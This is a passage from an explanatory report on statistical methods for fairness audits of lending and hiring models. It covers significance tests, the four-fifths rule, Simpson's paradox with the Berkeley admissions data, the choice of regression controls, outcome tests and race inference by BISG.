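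### Testing whether chance could explain the gap

Suppose that Black and White applicants really have the same chance of approval. The best estimate of that shared rate is the rate for everyone, which in the loan example is p = 5,700/10,000, or 57%. The two-proportion z test divides the observed gap by the standard error the gap would have under this assumption:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ].

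For the lender, z is 0.15/0.0124, or about 12. By convention, a result is called "statistically significant" if z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96, which would happen only 5% of the time if the true rates were equal. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal. People often misread it as the probability that the lender treats everyone equally, a probability no significance test can provide.

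The z test approximates the effects of chance with a bell curve, and the approximation is poor in small samples. Fisher's exact test avoids it by counting possibilities. Take the small lender from the start of this report, which approved 48 of 80 White and 9 of 20 Black applicants. If race had nothing to do with approval, the 57 approvals would be like 57 names drawn from a hat containing all 100. The probability that exactly k of them belong to Black applicants is

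C(20, k) × C(80, 57 − k) / C(100, 57),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up the probabilities for 9 or fewer gives 17%. Including the outcomes at the other end that are at least as unlikely, 14 or more, gives a p-value of 31%. The z test gives 23% for the same data. An auditor would reach the same conclusion from either figure, but in a closer case the choice of test can decide the result. Watkins and Chen note that courts then have to choose on the facts of the case.

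### "Two or three standard deviations"

Judges usually express significance in standard deviations, the same units as z here. This usage comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about the exclusion of Mexican Americans from grand juries in a Texas county. The Court suggested in a footnote that in a large sample, a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. The gap in that case was about 29 standard deviations.

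The Court repeated the phrase the same year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, a case about a school district in suburban St. Louis. Over two years the district had hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 were Black. With the city included, 15.4% of the area's teachers were Black, so the expected number of Black hires was about 62. The standard deviation was √(405 × 0.154 × 0.846), or 7.3, which made the shortfall more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the Black share was 5.7%, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The choice of comparison pool determined whether the gap was significant, and the Court sent the case back to the lower court to decide which pool was right.

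Neither case concerned disparate impact, but courts have applied the phrase "two or three standard deviations" to disparate impact cases too. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of 4.6% and three to 0.27%, so a court could treat a gap of two and a half standard deviations as significant or not. Raghavan and Kim report that courts have used cut-offs of 10%, 5% and 1%.

Courts never made the four-fifths rule decisive. In 1988 the Supreme Court described it as no more than a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.8 does not always support a claim, especially in a small sample, and a ratio above 0.8 does not clear an employer. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a drug test that nearly all Black and white officers had passed. The ratio of the pass rates was close to 1, but the appeals court accepted a statistically significant difference as enough to get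 past the first stage of the claim.

A significant result rules out only chance as a plausible explanation for a gap. A z of 12 is equally consistent with a flaw in the model and with Black and White applicants differing in income or in the loans they ask for.

### Three lenders and an interval

The disagreement between the two checks is easiest to see with lenders of different sizes.

| | Small lender | Loan example | Very large lender |
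|---|---|---|---|
| White approvals | 48 of 80 (60%) | 4,800 of 8,000 (60%) | 480,000 of 800,000 (60%) |
| Black approvals | 9 of 20 (45%) | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 119,000 of 200,000 (59.5%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| z | 1.2 | 12 | 4.1 |
| 95% interval for the ratio | 0.45 to 1.26 | 0.71 to 0.79 | 0.988 to 0.996 |
| Extra Black approvals at the White rate | 3 | 300 | 1,000 |

The small lender fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap isn't statistically significant. The very large lender passes the rule, but its gap is significant. Neither check can replace the other, because z depends on the number of applicants and the ratio doesn't. If approval rates stay the same, a hundred times as many applicants multiplies z by ten, so an auditor with enough records will find almost any gap significant.

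The interval in the table combines both kinds of information. An auditor calculates it on a logarithmic scale, because ratios are lopsided: they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. If R is the impact ratio, the limits are

R × exp( ±1.96 × √[ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂) ] ).

Intervals built this way contain the true ratio in about 95% of samples. They account only for chance variation between samples, and guessed group labels would add further uncertainty.

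An interval gives information that a pass or a fail does not. For the small lender, it runs from a severe disparity against Black applicants to a moderate one in their favour. "Not significant" is accurate here, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the lender has no problem. The interval shows that the data are inconclusive. In the loan example, the whole interval lies below 0.8, so the lender can't plausibly argue that its true ratio meets the rule and that it had an unlucky year. For the very large lender, the interval shows that there is almost certainly a gap of between 0.4% and 1.2% of the White rate.

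### Practical significance

A gap is practically significant if it is large enough to matter, but there is no agreed formula for measuring this. Raghavan and Kim note that some courts require practical significance in addition to statistical significance, and that these courts sometimes measure it with the four-fifths ratio but often use something else. Other courts do not require it, including the appeals court in the Boston case, which declined to partly because nobody had offered a precise standard.

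A gap can also be measured by the number of people it affects, which may rank lenders differently than the ratio does. Approving Black applicants at the White rate would give 3 more people a loan at the small lender, 300 in the loan example and 1,000 at the very large lender, where the ratio looks best. A regulator with limited staff might reasonably care most about the 1,000, while a judge deciding whether the very large lender's model is defensible might care more that its approval rate for Black applicants is only half a percentage point below the White rate.

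It seems best to choose the smallest gap that would matter before looking at the data, because an auditor who chooses afterwards can nearly always find a standard that gives the preferred answer. The auditor can then compare the interval with that gap. If a ratio below 0.95 would matter, the very large lender clearly meets the standard, the lender in the loan example clearly fails it, and there is too little data to judge the small lender.

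### The case against the four-fifths rule

Raghavan and Kim object that the rule is not the law and that it ignores sample size. They compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10. They correctly call the larger firm's disparity clearly more meaningful, but its z is only 1.63 and its p-value is just over 10%, so it would miss all three significance cut-offs they list. Replacing the rule with a significance test would therefore have cleared both firms, even though each hired a third fewer women than men.

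Raghavan and Kim also worry about developers who use the ratio as a target while building a model. The ratio depends only on how many people in each group the model selects, not on which ones. A developer could reach 0.8 by approving extra Black applicants at random, which would lead to loans that people can't repay while creditworthy Black applicants still get rejected. Raghavan and Kim would rather developers combine selection rates with other tests.

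Watkins and Chen accuse their own field, computer science, of mistaking the four-fifths rule, a single screening step, for the whole of disparate impact law. They trace the mistake to a definition by Michael Feldman and colleagues, under which a data set "has disparate impact" if the minority's selection rate is at most 0.8 times the majority's. Popular fairness software then adopted the rule. The definition leaves out every exception in the Guidelines, and a ratio of exactly 0.8 fails under it but passes under the Guidelines. The Guidelines also compare each group with the group that has the highest rate, so they can flag a disparity against the majority, which the definition can't.

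Watkins and Chen describe a legal analysis that involves choosing a comparison pool and a suitable test, linking the gap to a policy, and weighing the defence. Software that prints "disparate impact: no" skips these steps. The label is especially misleading in lending, because the main federal lending regulations did not mention the four-fifths rule even when they recognised disparate impact, and lenders often use other metrics. But Watkins and Chen go too far when they call the four-fifths metric irrelevant to a legal finding. Courts have sometimes accepted a ratio below 0.8 as enough for the first stage of an employment case.

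### The case for keeping a simple screen

The Guidelines do not rely on significance tests because, according to the EEOC commentary, a test on a small sample will often fail to confirm even a large real difference.

If the small lender's true approval rates are 60% and 45%, a z test at the 5% level would detect the gap in only about 23% of samples of this size (the test's power). The four-fifths rule would flag the gap in about 58% of samples, but it would also raise more false alarms. If both groups had a true approval rate of 57%, the Black approval rate would still fall below 80% of the other group's in about 16% of samples.

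However, a z test with its cut-off lowered from 1.96 to about 1 would have nearly the same detection and false alarm rates, so the ratio itself is not a better measure. In a sample this small, the four-fifths rule amounts to a lenient significance test, although nobody chose how lenient it should be. The exception for small numbers then removes much of the rule's advantage, because it excuses a gap that is not statistically significant.

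The stronger argument for the four-fifths rule is that anyone can apply it and check the result. A false alarm rate of 16% is tolerable when the rule is used only to choose cases for closer review. The rule also spares large employers from defending trivial gaps. I would keep it as a first look at hiring data, provided that the auditor publishes the counts and the interval alongside the ratio, but I would not use it to decide whether a model is acceptable.

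### Too many comparisons

Audits rarely compare only two groups. Suppose a lender compares ten groups with a reference group for each of two products, and no real differences exist. Each of the 20 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each needs a p-value below 0.25%, or a z of about 3. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real gaps. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. For a screen of several hundred groups, an auditor may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups instead of the chance of any false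 alarm.

The loan example's z of 12 would remain significant under any of these corrections. The small lender's test has only 23% power, which would fall to about 4% with a cut-off of 3. It is better to name a few main comparisons before seeing the data and treat the rest as leads to test on data from new applicants.

Comparing each group with whichever group has the highest rate, as New York's audits do, can exaggerate gaps between small groups. An auditor can avoid this by fixing the comparison group in advance or by comparing each group with everyone else.

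### Intersections and small groups

The Guidelines require separate comparisons by race and by sex but not for combinations such as Black women. The EEOC's reasoning in its commentary is that a neutral procedure with no impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. But suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of four groups and hires 60 White men, 60 White women, 60 Black men and 42 Black women. Black applicants are hired at 85% of the rate for White applicants, and women at 85% of the rate for men, so both comparisons pass the four-fifths rule, even though Black women are hired at only 70% of the rate for each other group.

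The selection-rate ratio is 0.85 for Black applicants compared with White applicants, and also 0.85 for women compared with men. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, and neither gap is statistically significant (z = 1.8 for each). But the ratio for Black women compared with any of the other three groups is 0.70. Comparing Black women with all other applicants gives a z of 3.1, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for four groups. Auditors can catch such gaps by testing combinations of race and sex directly, as New York City requires.

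Each extra characteristic used to divide applicants makes the groups smaller, which lowers the test's power. If a fifth of applicants are Black and the true approval rates are 60% and 45%, an auditor needs about 535 applications, 107 of them from Black applicants, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. An auditor should do this calculation before the audit, because a test with little power will probably show no significant gap whether or not one exists.

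If a group is too small, the auditor can combine several periods, as the Guidelines suggest, provided that the model and the applicants have stayed much the same. Another option is to pull each small group's rate towards the overall rate. If s of n people in a group succeed and the overall rate is r, the adjusted rate is

(s + m × r)/(n + m),

where m reflects how similar the groups usually are. In the New York example with four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, one man's score could move the group's rate from 75% to 50%. With r at 50% and m at 20, the rate moves only from 54% to 50%. The adjustment prevents false alarms but can also hide a real problem. Even if none of the four had succeeded, the adjusted rate would be 42%. An auditor who uses this method should publish the raw counts as well and avoid presenting an average-looking rate as evidence of fair treatment.

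### Checking a live model again and again

Lenders often monitor a deployed model every month. If the model treats the groups equally and the lender tests each month's applications at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Raising the cut-off from 1.96 to 3 reduces this to about 3%. In the loan example, with 10,000 applications spread evenly over a year, the stricter test would still detect the 15-point gap in about 69% of individual months and almost always within three months.

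Some lenders instead test all the data collected so far. Successive results are then similar because they share most of their records, but ten evenly spaced tests still produce at least one false alarm 19% of the time. Raising the cut-off to about 2.56 for every test brings this back to 5%. This works only if the lender fixes the number of tests in advance, and monitoring usually has no planned end. For open-ended monitoring, statisticians use confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that all contain the true value with 95% probability. These intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, so they take longer to detect a real gap.

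Cumulative data can also hide a new problem. If a lender updates its model in October and the ratio drops, nine months of good results will dilute the change. The lender should restart the count whenever the model changes, and set the alarm to flag only gaps that are both large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance. An alarm based on significance alone will flag a ratio of 0.99 after a few years of records.

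## Pooling or splitting the data: Simpson's paradox and the choice of controls

Even when a significance test rules out chance, it doesn't show where a gap comes from. Suppose the lender in the loan example offers two products. Its model approves 70% of applicants for product A and 30% for product B, whatever their race, and the totals are the same as before.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Ratio |
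|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 4,200 of 6,000 (70%) | 525 of 750 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Product B | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 375 of 1,250 (30%) | 1.00 |
| Both products | 4,800 of 8,000 (60%) | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | 0.75 |

The pooled ratio is 0.75, although neither product has a gap, because Black and White applicants apply for the two products in different proportions. 75% of White applicants apply for product A, but only 37.5% of Black applicants do, and an application for A is 40 percentage points more likely to succeed. Multiplying the difference in shares (0.375) by the difference in success rates (0.40) gives the whole 15-point gap.

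Now suppose the model approves Black applicants at 72% for product A and 32% for product B, slightly above the White rates. It approves 940 of them, or 47%, and the pooled ratio is still only 0.78. Black applicants do better on each product but worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. It can happen in New York's audits when they pool employers with different pass marks.

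An auditor can work out how much of a gap comes from the mix. For each product k, let w and b be the shares of White and Black applicants who apply for it, and W and B their approval rates. Then

overall gap = Σ (wₖ − bₖ) × Wₖ + Σ bₖ × (Wₖ − Bₖ).

The first sum is the part of the gap due to the mix of applications, and the second is the part due to different approval rates within products. With the 72% and 32% rates, the sums are 15 points and −2 points, which add up to the observed gap of 13 points.

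### Berkeley's graduate admissions in 1973

The best-known real case comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975), Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed 12,763 applications for autumn 1973. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women, an impact ratio of 0.78. It admitted 277 fewer women than it would have at the overall rate, a shortfall of more than ten standard deviations.

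Individual departments made most of these decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Only four of the 85 departments they could test had a statistically significant gap against women, with a combined shortfall of 26 women. Six had a significant gap against men, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

The pooled gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that were hard to get into. They made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering. To allow for this, Bickel and colleagues multiplied the number of women who applied to each department by its overall admission rate and added up the results. Berkeley admitted 60 more women than this calculation predicted. If sex had made no difference within departments, the probability of a surplus that large would have been 0.16%.

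The textbook extract Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, gives the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Total applicants | Women's share of applicants | Women's admission rate | Men's admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 82% | 62% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 68% | 63% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 34% | 37% |
| D | 792 | 47% | 35% | 33% |
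| E | 584 | 67% | 24% | 28% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 7% | 6% |
| All six | 4,526 | 41% | 30% | 45% |

Freedman and colleagues also calculate what the overall admission rates would be if men and women had applied to the six departments in the same proportions. The men's rate falls to 39% and the women's rises to 43%. Almost all the women's advantage comes from department A, where the calculation applies a rate observed for 108 women to 933 applicants. Without department A, both rates are about 33%.

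Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole. But in their view, upbringing and schooling had pushed women towards crowded fields with less funding and poorer job prospects, so the pooled gap reflected a real disadvantage that arose before anyone applied to Berkeley.

Their verdict on the committees also assumes that the men and women applying to a given department were equally qualified, which they had no practical way to check. If only unusually strong women applied to engineering, equal admission rates there would be a sign of bias against women.

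### Why arithmetic can't choose between the figures

The World Economics Association's *Simpson's Paradox* argues that the Berkeley numbers alone cannot show which comparison is correct, because the answer depends on what caused them. The same is true of the loan example, where at least three different histories could produce the same table.

In one of them, product A is a loan secured on savings, product B is unsecured, and applicants choose freely between them. The chain of causes is

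race → family wealth → type of loan requested → approval.

If the lender has good reason to approve fewer unsecured loans, comparing people who asked for the same type of loan is a fair test of its decisions, and that comparison gives a ratio of 1.00. The 0.75 ratio still accurately describes who gets credit, but it mostly reflects a difference in wealth that the lender did not create.

The chain is different if loan officers steer Black customers towards product B:

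race → officer's advice → type of loan requested → approval.

Here the lender caused the difference in products by steering Black applicants to B. Splitting by product compares those applicants with White applicants who applied for B without being steered. Both groups have the same 30% approval rate, so the comparison does not detect the discrimination.

Finally, the product may be part of the system under audit. Suppose applicants simply ask for a loan, and the lender's software assigns them a product partly by postcode:

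race → postcode → product assigned by the software → approval.

The lender may not have intended any harm, but it decides which product each applicant is assigned, and splitting the data by product removes the effect of that decision from the measurement. The pooled figure is the right starting point, and the auditor can also measure the assignment directly. The lender assigns Product A to 37.5% of Black applicants and 75% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.50.

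Real lenders will often fall between these cases. Some Black applicants may prefer product B, and others may ask for it because an officer discouraged them from trying for A. Steering can also distort the comparison within a product. If officers let only the strongest Black applicants apply for A, an approval rate of 70% for both groups means the model is undervaluing the Black applicants. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes the general point that comparing a model's performance group by group may give invalid results when some process has selected who appears in the data, unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked.

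### When a fair total hides an unfair part

Pooling can also make a process look better than its parts. The main legal authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). A Connecticut state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor jobs to pass a written test. Of the 48 Black candidates, 54% passed, which was about 68% of the pass rate for the 259 White candidates. The agency then promoted from those who passed, promoting about 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the White ones. It argued that this "bottom line" was a defense to any claim about the test.

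The Court disagreed by five votes to four, holding that the overall result neither barred a disparate impact claim by the Black employees who had failed nor gave the employer a defence to it. The majority reasoned that the law protects individuals, and a person shut out by an unjustified test gains nothing when the employer promotes someone else of the same race. The dissenters replied that disparate impact is by definition a claim about groups, so the result for the group should decide the claim.

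Under the Uniform Guidelines, agencies usually examine the separate stages of a selection process only if the overall ratio fails. This helps an agency decide where to spend its time, but under *Teal* an employer that relies on it can still lose in court. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for every pass-or-fail stage, even when the overall ratio looks fair.

A recent audit in Spain shows that an overall figure can be too reassuring. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from Barcelona city council's job-matching service. The service's analysts search a commercial database and send employers a shortlist. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. But for full-time jobs, the service shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. The ratio was 0.79 for jobs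 with mid-range salaries and 1.03 for part-time jobs.

Galdón-Clavell presents these as disparities that the aggregate figure masked, but pooling only partly explains the masking, because the aggregate figure measures hiring and the others measure shortlisting. The pooled shortlisting rates differed by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022, so an auditor who looked at shortlisting would have noticed a gap even in the pooled data. The records contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience, and 24% lack gender, so they can't show whether the database, the analysts or differences between candidates produced the low ratios.

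### The cost of splitting

Splitting the data can reveal unfairness within subgroups even when a model is fair overall, but finer splits, such as by combinations of race and sex, have less statistical power. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a "no-power zone" in which a subgroup is too small for any test to detect a disparity.

If the lender's 10,000 applications came equally from 100 branches, each branch would have 80 White and 20 Black applicants, like the small lender whose test had only 23% power.

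Many small comparisons also produce false alarms. At Berkeley, a gap as large as the worst department's would occur by chance in any one department only 69 times in 100,000. But with 85 departments, the probability of finding at least one such gap is about 5.7%.

The calculation that Bickel and colleagues used avoids much of this problem by comparing people only within each department, then adding up the evidence across departments. If every one of the 100 branches approved 60% of White and 45% of Black applicants, each would have about 2.4 fewer Black approvals than expected. A shortfall of that size is unremarkable in one branch, but the total shortfall of 240 is about twelve standard deviations. The method's weakness is that opposite gaps cancel, so the total could be zero if half the branches favoured Black applicants and half favoured White applicants.

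### Leaving out a control, or including the wrong one

Applicants differ in many ways besides the product they want, so auditors usually use regression. It estimates how much approval rates differ by race among applicants with the same values of other recorded variables, called controls.

Omitted-variable bias occurs when the auditor leaves out something that legitimately affects decisions and differs between groups. For example, if loan officers consider payment history but the auditor's data don't include it, the regression can suggest discrimination where there is none.

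Controlling for every available variable creates the opposite problem, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named included-variable bias. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) uses his example of *Griggs*, in which workers challenged a power company's diploma requirement. A regression that controlled for having a diploma would compare Black and White workers with the same education and find a smaller racial gap. The control would therefore hide the effect of the requirement that the workers were challenging.

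Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, use a simple formula to show how the choice of controls changes a measured racial gap. Suppose an employer promotes only workers with diplomas, and among them the chance of promotion rises with experience, which doesn't differ by race. Half the workers are Black, half of all workers have a diploma, and ρ is the correlation between being Black and having one. Among workers with the same experience and diploma status, the racial gap in promotion is zero. If we control only for experience, the gap averages ρ/2. For example, if 30% of Black workers and 70% of White workers have diplomas, ρ is −0.4 and the promotion rate averages 20 percentage points lower for Black workers.

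A model that doesn't use race gives the same result to any two people with identical inputs, so an auditor who controls properly for all the inputs will find no racial gap, however badly the model treats one group. A regression with these controls can help show whether race directly affected the decisions, which is relevant to disparate treatment, but it is a poor test for disparate impact.

### Adjusting only for risk

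Jung and colleagues propose a method called risk-adjusted regression. Instead of controlling for each variable separately, the auditor combines them into one estimate of what the decision-maker legitimately cares about, such as the probability that an applicant would repay. The auditor then compares the decisions for people with the same estimate, using

approval rate = βgroup + βrisk × R,

where R is the estimated risk. The difference between the Black and White values of βgroup is the risk-adjusted disparity. A variable such as postcode affects the comparison only to the extent that it helps predict repayment. In the last step, the auditor calculates how much the result could change if the risk estimates were wrong.

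The researchers tested the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. The decision was whether to frisk the person for a weapon, so a higher frisk rate is worse for a group. They trained the risk model on frisks from the first two years and applied it to all stops in the last two.

| Controls | Extra frisks of Black and Hispanic pedestrians, in percentage points |
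|---|---|
| None | 13 to 14 |
| All recorded variables | 3 to 4 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | about 15 |

The standard errors were all below 0.2 points, so the choice of controls affected the estimates far more than chance did. Controlling for everything shrank the gap because it adjusted for reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which poorly predicted whether someone had a weapon. Controlling for risk widened the gap slightly because the White pedestrians police stopped were more likely to be armed, yet officers frisked them less often.

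An earlier version of the work, *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018), includes a simulation of police stops in which the true disparity is known. Race played no direct part in the simulated decisions, but Black pedestrians had about 1.6 times the odds of being frisked compared with equally risky White pedestrians. The regression with all the controls showed almost no gap, while the risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true disparity. This is encouraging, but the simulated officers relied almost entirely on information that the analysts also had, which real officers and lenders may not do.

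### How far to trust a risk estimate

In the loan example, the risk-adjusted gap depends on how likely each product's applicants are to repay. If applicants for A and B are equally likely to repay, and the model approves them without regard to risk within each product, the gap is the full 15 points. If every applicant for A has a 95% chance of repaying and every applicant for B has an 80% chance, people with the same risk have applied for the same product, and the gap is zero.

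As with error rates, the auditor has repayment records only for people who received loans. In New York, officers frisked even the lowest-risk pedestrians more than 40% of the time, so the data covered the whole range of risk. But if a lender has a strict cut-off, the auditor has to extrapolate to everyone below it. Controlling for the lender's own credit score instead would reveal no disparity, because a model with a single cut-off always treats people with equal scores alike.

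Jung and colleagues removed 20 variables about the circumstances of each stop to see how much missing information might matter. The risk estimates changed by an average of 0.7 percentage points, a large change when only 1.7% of frisks found a weapon. With errors of that size, the disparity would still be at least 7.5 points. The result might be less robust with a lender's data, so an auditor would need to repeat the test.

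The outcome can also be a poor measure. Risk models for bail decisions often predict arrests because nobody can observe all crime, and Stanford HAI, a research institute, explains that such models can predict arrests well but estimate the real risk poorly. Lenders can influence even a seemingly more objective outcome like loan repayment. If loan officers steer Black customers to a more expensive loan and the higher payments cause defaults, the risk model will attribute the effects of steering to the borrowers.

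Even perfect risk estimates may not determine which group fared worse. In the New York data, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black pedestrians, but at high risk they frisked Black pedestrians more often. The answer depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels, and Jung and colleagues know of no court that has settled the question.

Despite these limits, the method fits the stages of a legal claim better than a regression that includes every control. The pooled gap is evidence for the first stage, and Jung and colleagues place the risk-adjusted gap at the second stage, where the lender offers its justification.

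### Why success rates among accepted people can mislead

The economist Gary Becker suggested avoiding controls by comparing what happens after a decision, which is called an outcome test. If Black borrowers repay more often than White borrowers, the lender may be demanding more of Black applicants. The test doesn't require the auditor to know everything the lender considered.

The outcome test can mislead because a cut-off limits how risky the weakest accepted applicant can be, while the repayment rate is an average over everyone accepted. In an example from Jung and colleagues, White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A lender that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance treats both groups alike. Yet its Black borrowers repay 99% of the time and its White borrowers 95%, so the test wrongly suggests discrimination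 against Black applicants.

The test can also miss discrimination. Suppose a lender requires at least a 90% chance of repayment from White applicants and 95% from Black applicants. If the White applicants it approves all have a 98% chance and the Black applicants it approves all have a 96% chance, Black borrowers will repay less often. By this test, the lender would appear to favour Black applicants, even though it rejects those with a 92% chance of repayment and would approve White applicants with the same chance.

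Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* and found that infra-marginality can produce misleading results in practice. Their alternative, the threshold test, jointly estimates each group's cut-off and risk distribution. But Jung and colleagues point out that the answer depends partly on the analyst's assumptions about the shape of those distributions.

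A simpler approach is to combine the outcome test with a comparison of decision rates. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), Gaebler and Goel prove that at least one of the two tests must point in the right direction if the groups' risk distributions satisfy a certain condition. Roughly, one group's share of applicants must rise or fall steadily as the chance of repayment increases. If the condition holds and the tests agree, the auditor can trust the result. The 99% and 95% example breaks the condition, so relying on agreement would not be safe there. In the loan example, Black applicants have a lower approval rate, but if 90% of borrowers in each group repay, as supposed earlier, the tests disagree and do not settle the question.

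### A procedure for choosing and reporting comparisons

An auditor should start by writing down the decision under review and how each possible control got its value. For product type, the auditor needs to find out whether customers chose it, an officer recommended it or software assigned it. Application logs, sales scripts and customer interviews can help answer this, ideally before the auditor calculates any ratios.

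The auditor can then publish the pooled and split results together, with the counts for each. If the lender had any influence over which product applicants received, the report should treat placement in product A as a separate outcome.

| Comparison | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in product A | 75% | 37.5% | 0.50 |
| Approval in product A | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |
| Approval in product B | 30% | 30% | 1.00 |
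| Approval overall | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |

Each further control needs a stated reason, such as evidence that it predicts repayment and that the lender's own conduct didn't produce it. A variable that predicts repayment only weakly should affect the comparison only weakly, which is the main advantage of adjusting for risk. If the auditor has inferred race from addresses, controls linked to location need extra care.

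The report should show the gap before and after each control is added. If two controls are closely related, as income and product type may be, whichever is added first will seem to explain most of the gap. The auditor should therefore try more than one order and publish every version, including any that reverse the result. If the lender can't show how its customers ended up in each product, the 0.75 should remain the main finding, with a note that the difference in products accounts for the whole gap.

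## Inferring race from names and addresses

The comparisons so far assume that the auditor knows each applicant's race. If the 10,000 applications in the loan example are for personal loans, the auditor will probably have to estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method was developed in health research, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used it to examine car lenders and other companies outside the mortgage market.

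### How BISG works

The auditor starts with a Census Bureau table of surnames. The version in the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) lists 151,671 surnames, each shared by at least 100 people in the 2000 census, and covers about 90% of the population. For each surname, the table gives the percentage of people in each of six racial and ethnic groups. Of people named Smith, for example, 73.35% were White and 22.22% were Black.

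The auditor then finds the census area that contains the applicant's address. The bureau used a block group, which is a small neighbourhood, if it had an exact street address, and otherwise the ZIP code. For each racial group, the auditor calculates what share of its members nationwide live in that area. Bayes' rule combines the two sources:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ],

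where r is the racial group, s the surname and g the area. The sum covers all six groups, and dividing by it makes the six probabilities add up to 1, a step called normalisation.

The CFPB's own example is a person named Smith in California, with the whole state as the area to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | BISG probability |
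|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |
| Total | 100% | | 8.06% | 100% |

A California address lowers the probability that someone named Smith is Black from 22% to 17%, because the state has 12% of American adults but only 6% of Black American adults. Knowing the neighbourhood can change the probability much more. It is 72% in an area where 60% of adults are Black and 40% are White, and 8% where 5% are Black and 95% are White.

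An auditor could easily multiply the surname shares by the first neighbourhood's own composition, 60% and 40%, by mistake and get 31% instead of 72%. The surname table already reflects that White people outnumber Black people nationally, so this shortcut counts that difference twice.

### What the formula assumes

BISG assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race, or P(g | r, s) = P(g | r). Under this assumption, a Black person named Smith is as likely to live in a given area as any other Black person. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, point out that the assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other. Suppose one extended Black family accounts for 9 of the 15 Smiths in the mostly White neighbourhood above. A Smith there has a 60% chance of being Black, but the formula still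 gives 8%.

Broad categories cause a similar problem. "Asian" includes people of Chinese, Korean and Indian origin, who tend to have different surnames and often live in different places. If an area's Asian residents are mostly Indian, someone there named Lee is less likely to be Asian than BISG would suggest.

The method also assumes that applicants have the same racial makeup as everyone else with the same name and address, but relatively few Black Americans apply for mortgages. When the CFPB added up the BISG probabilities for 190,435 mortgage applicants, it estimated that 14,262 were Black, 20% more than the 11,871 who had reported being Black.

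The bureau excluded applicants whose names were missing from the surname table, along with a few whose addresses it couldn't locate. These exclusions removed 12% of its original sample. They can bias the estimated approval gap, just as dropping applicants with blank race fields can.

### Adding first names

Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies each product by another term, P(f | r), the share of people in racial group r who have first name f. If the Californian Smith has a first name three times as common among Black people as in every other group, the probability of being Black rises from 17% to 37%.

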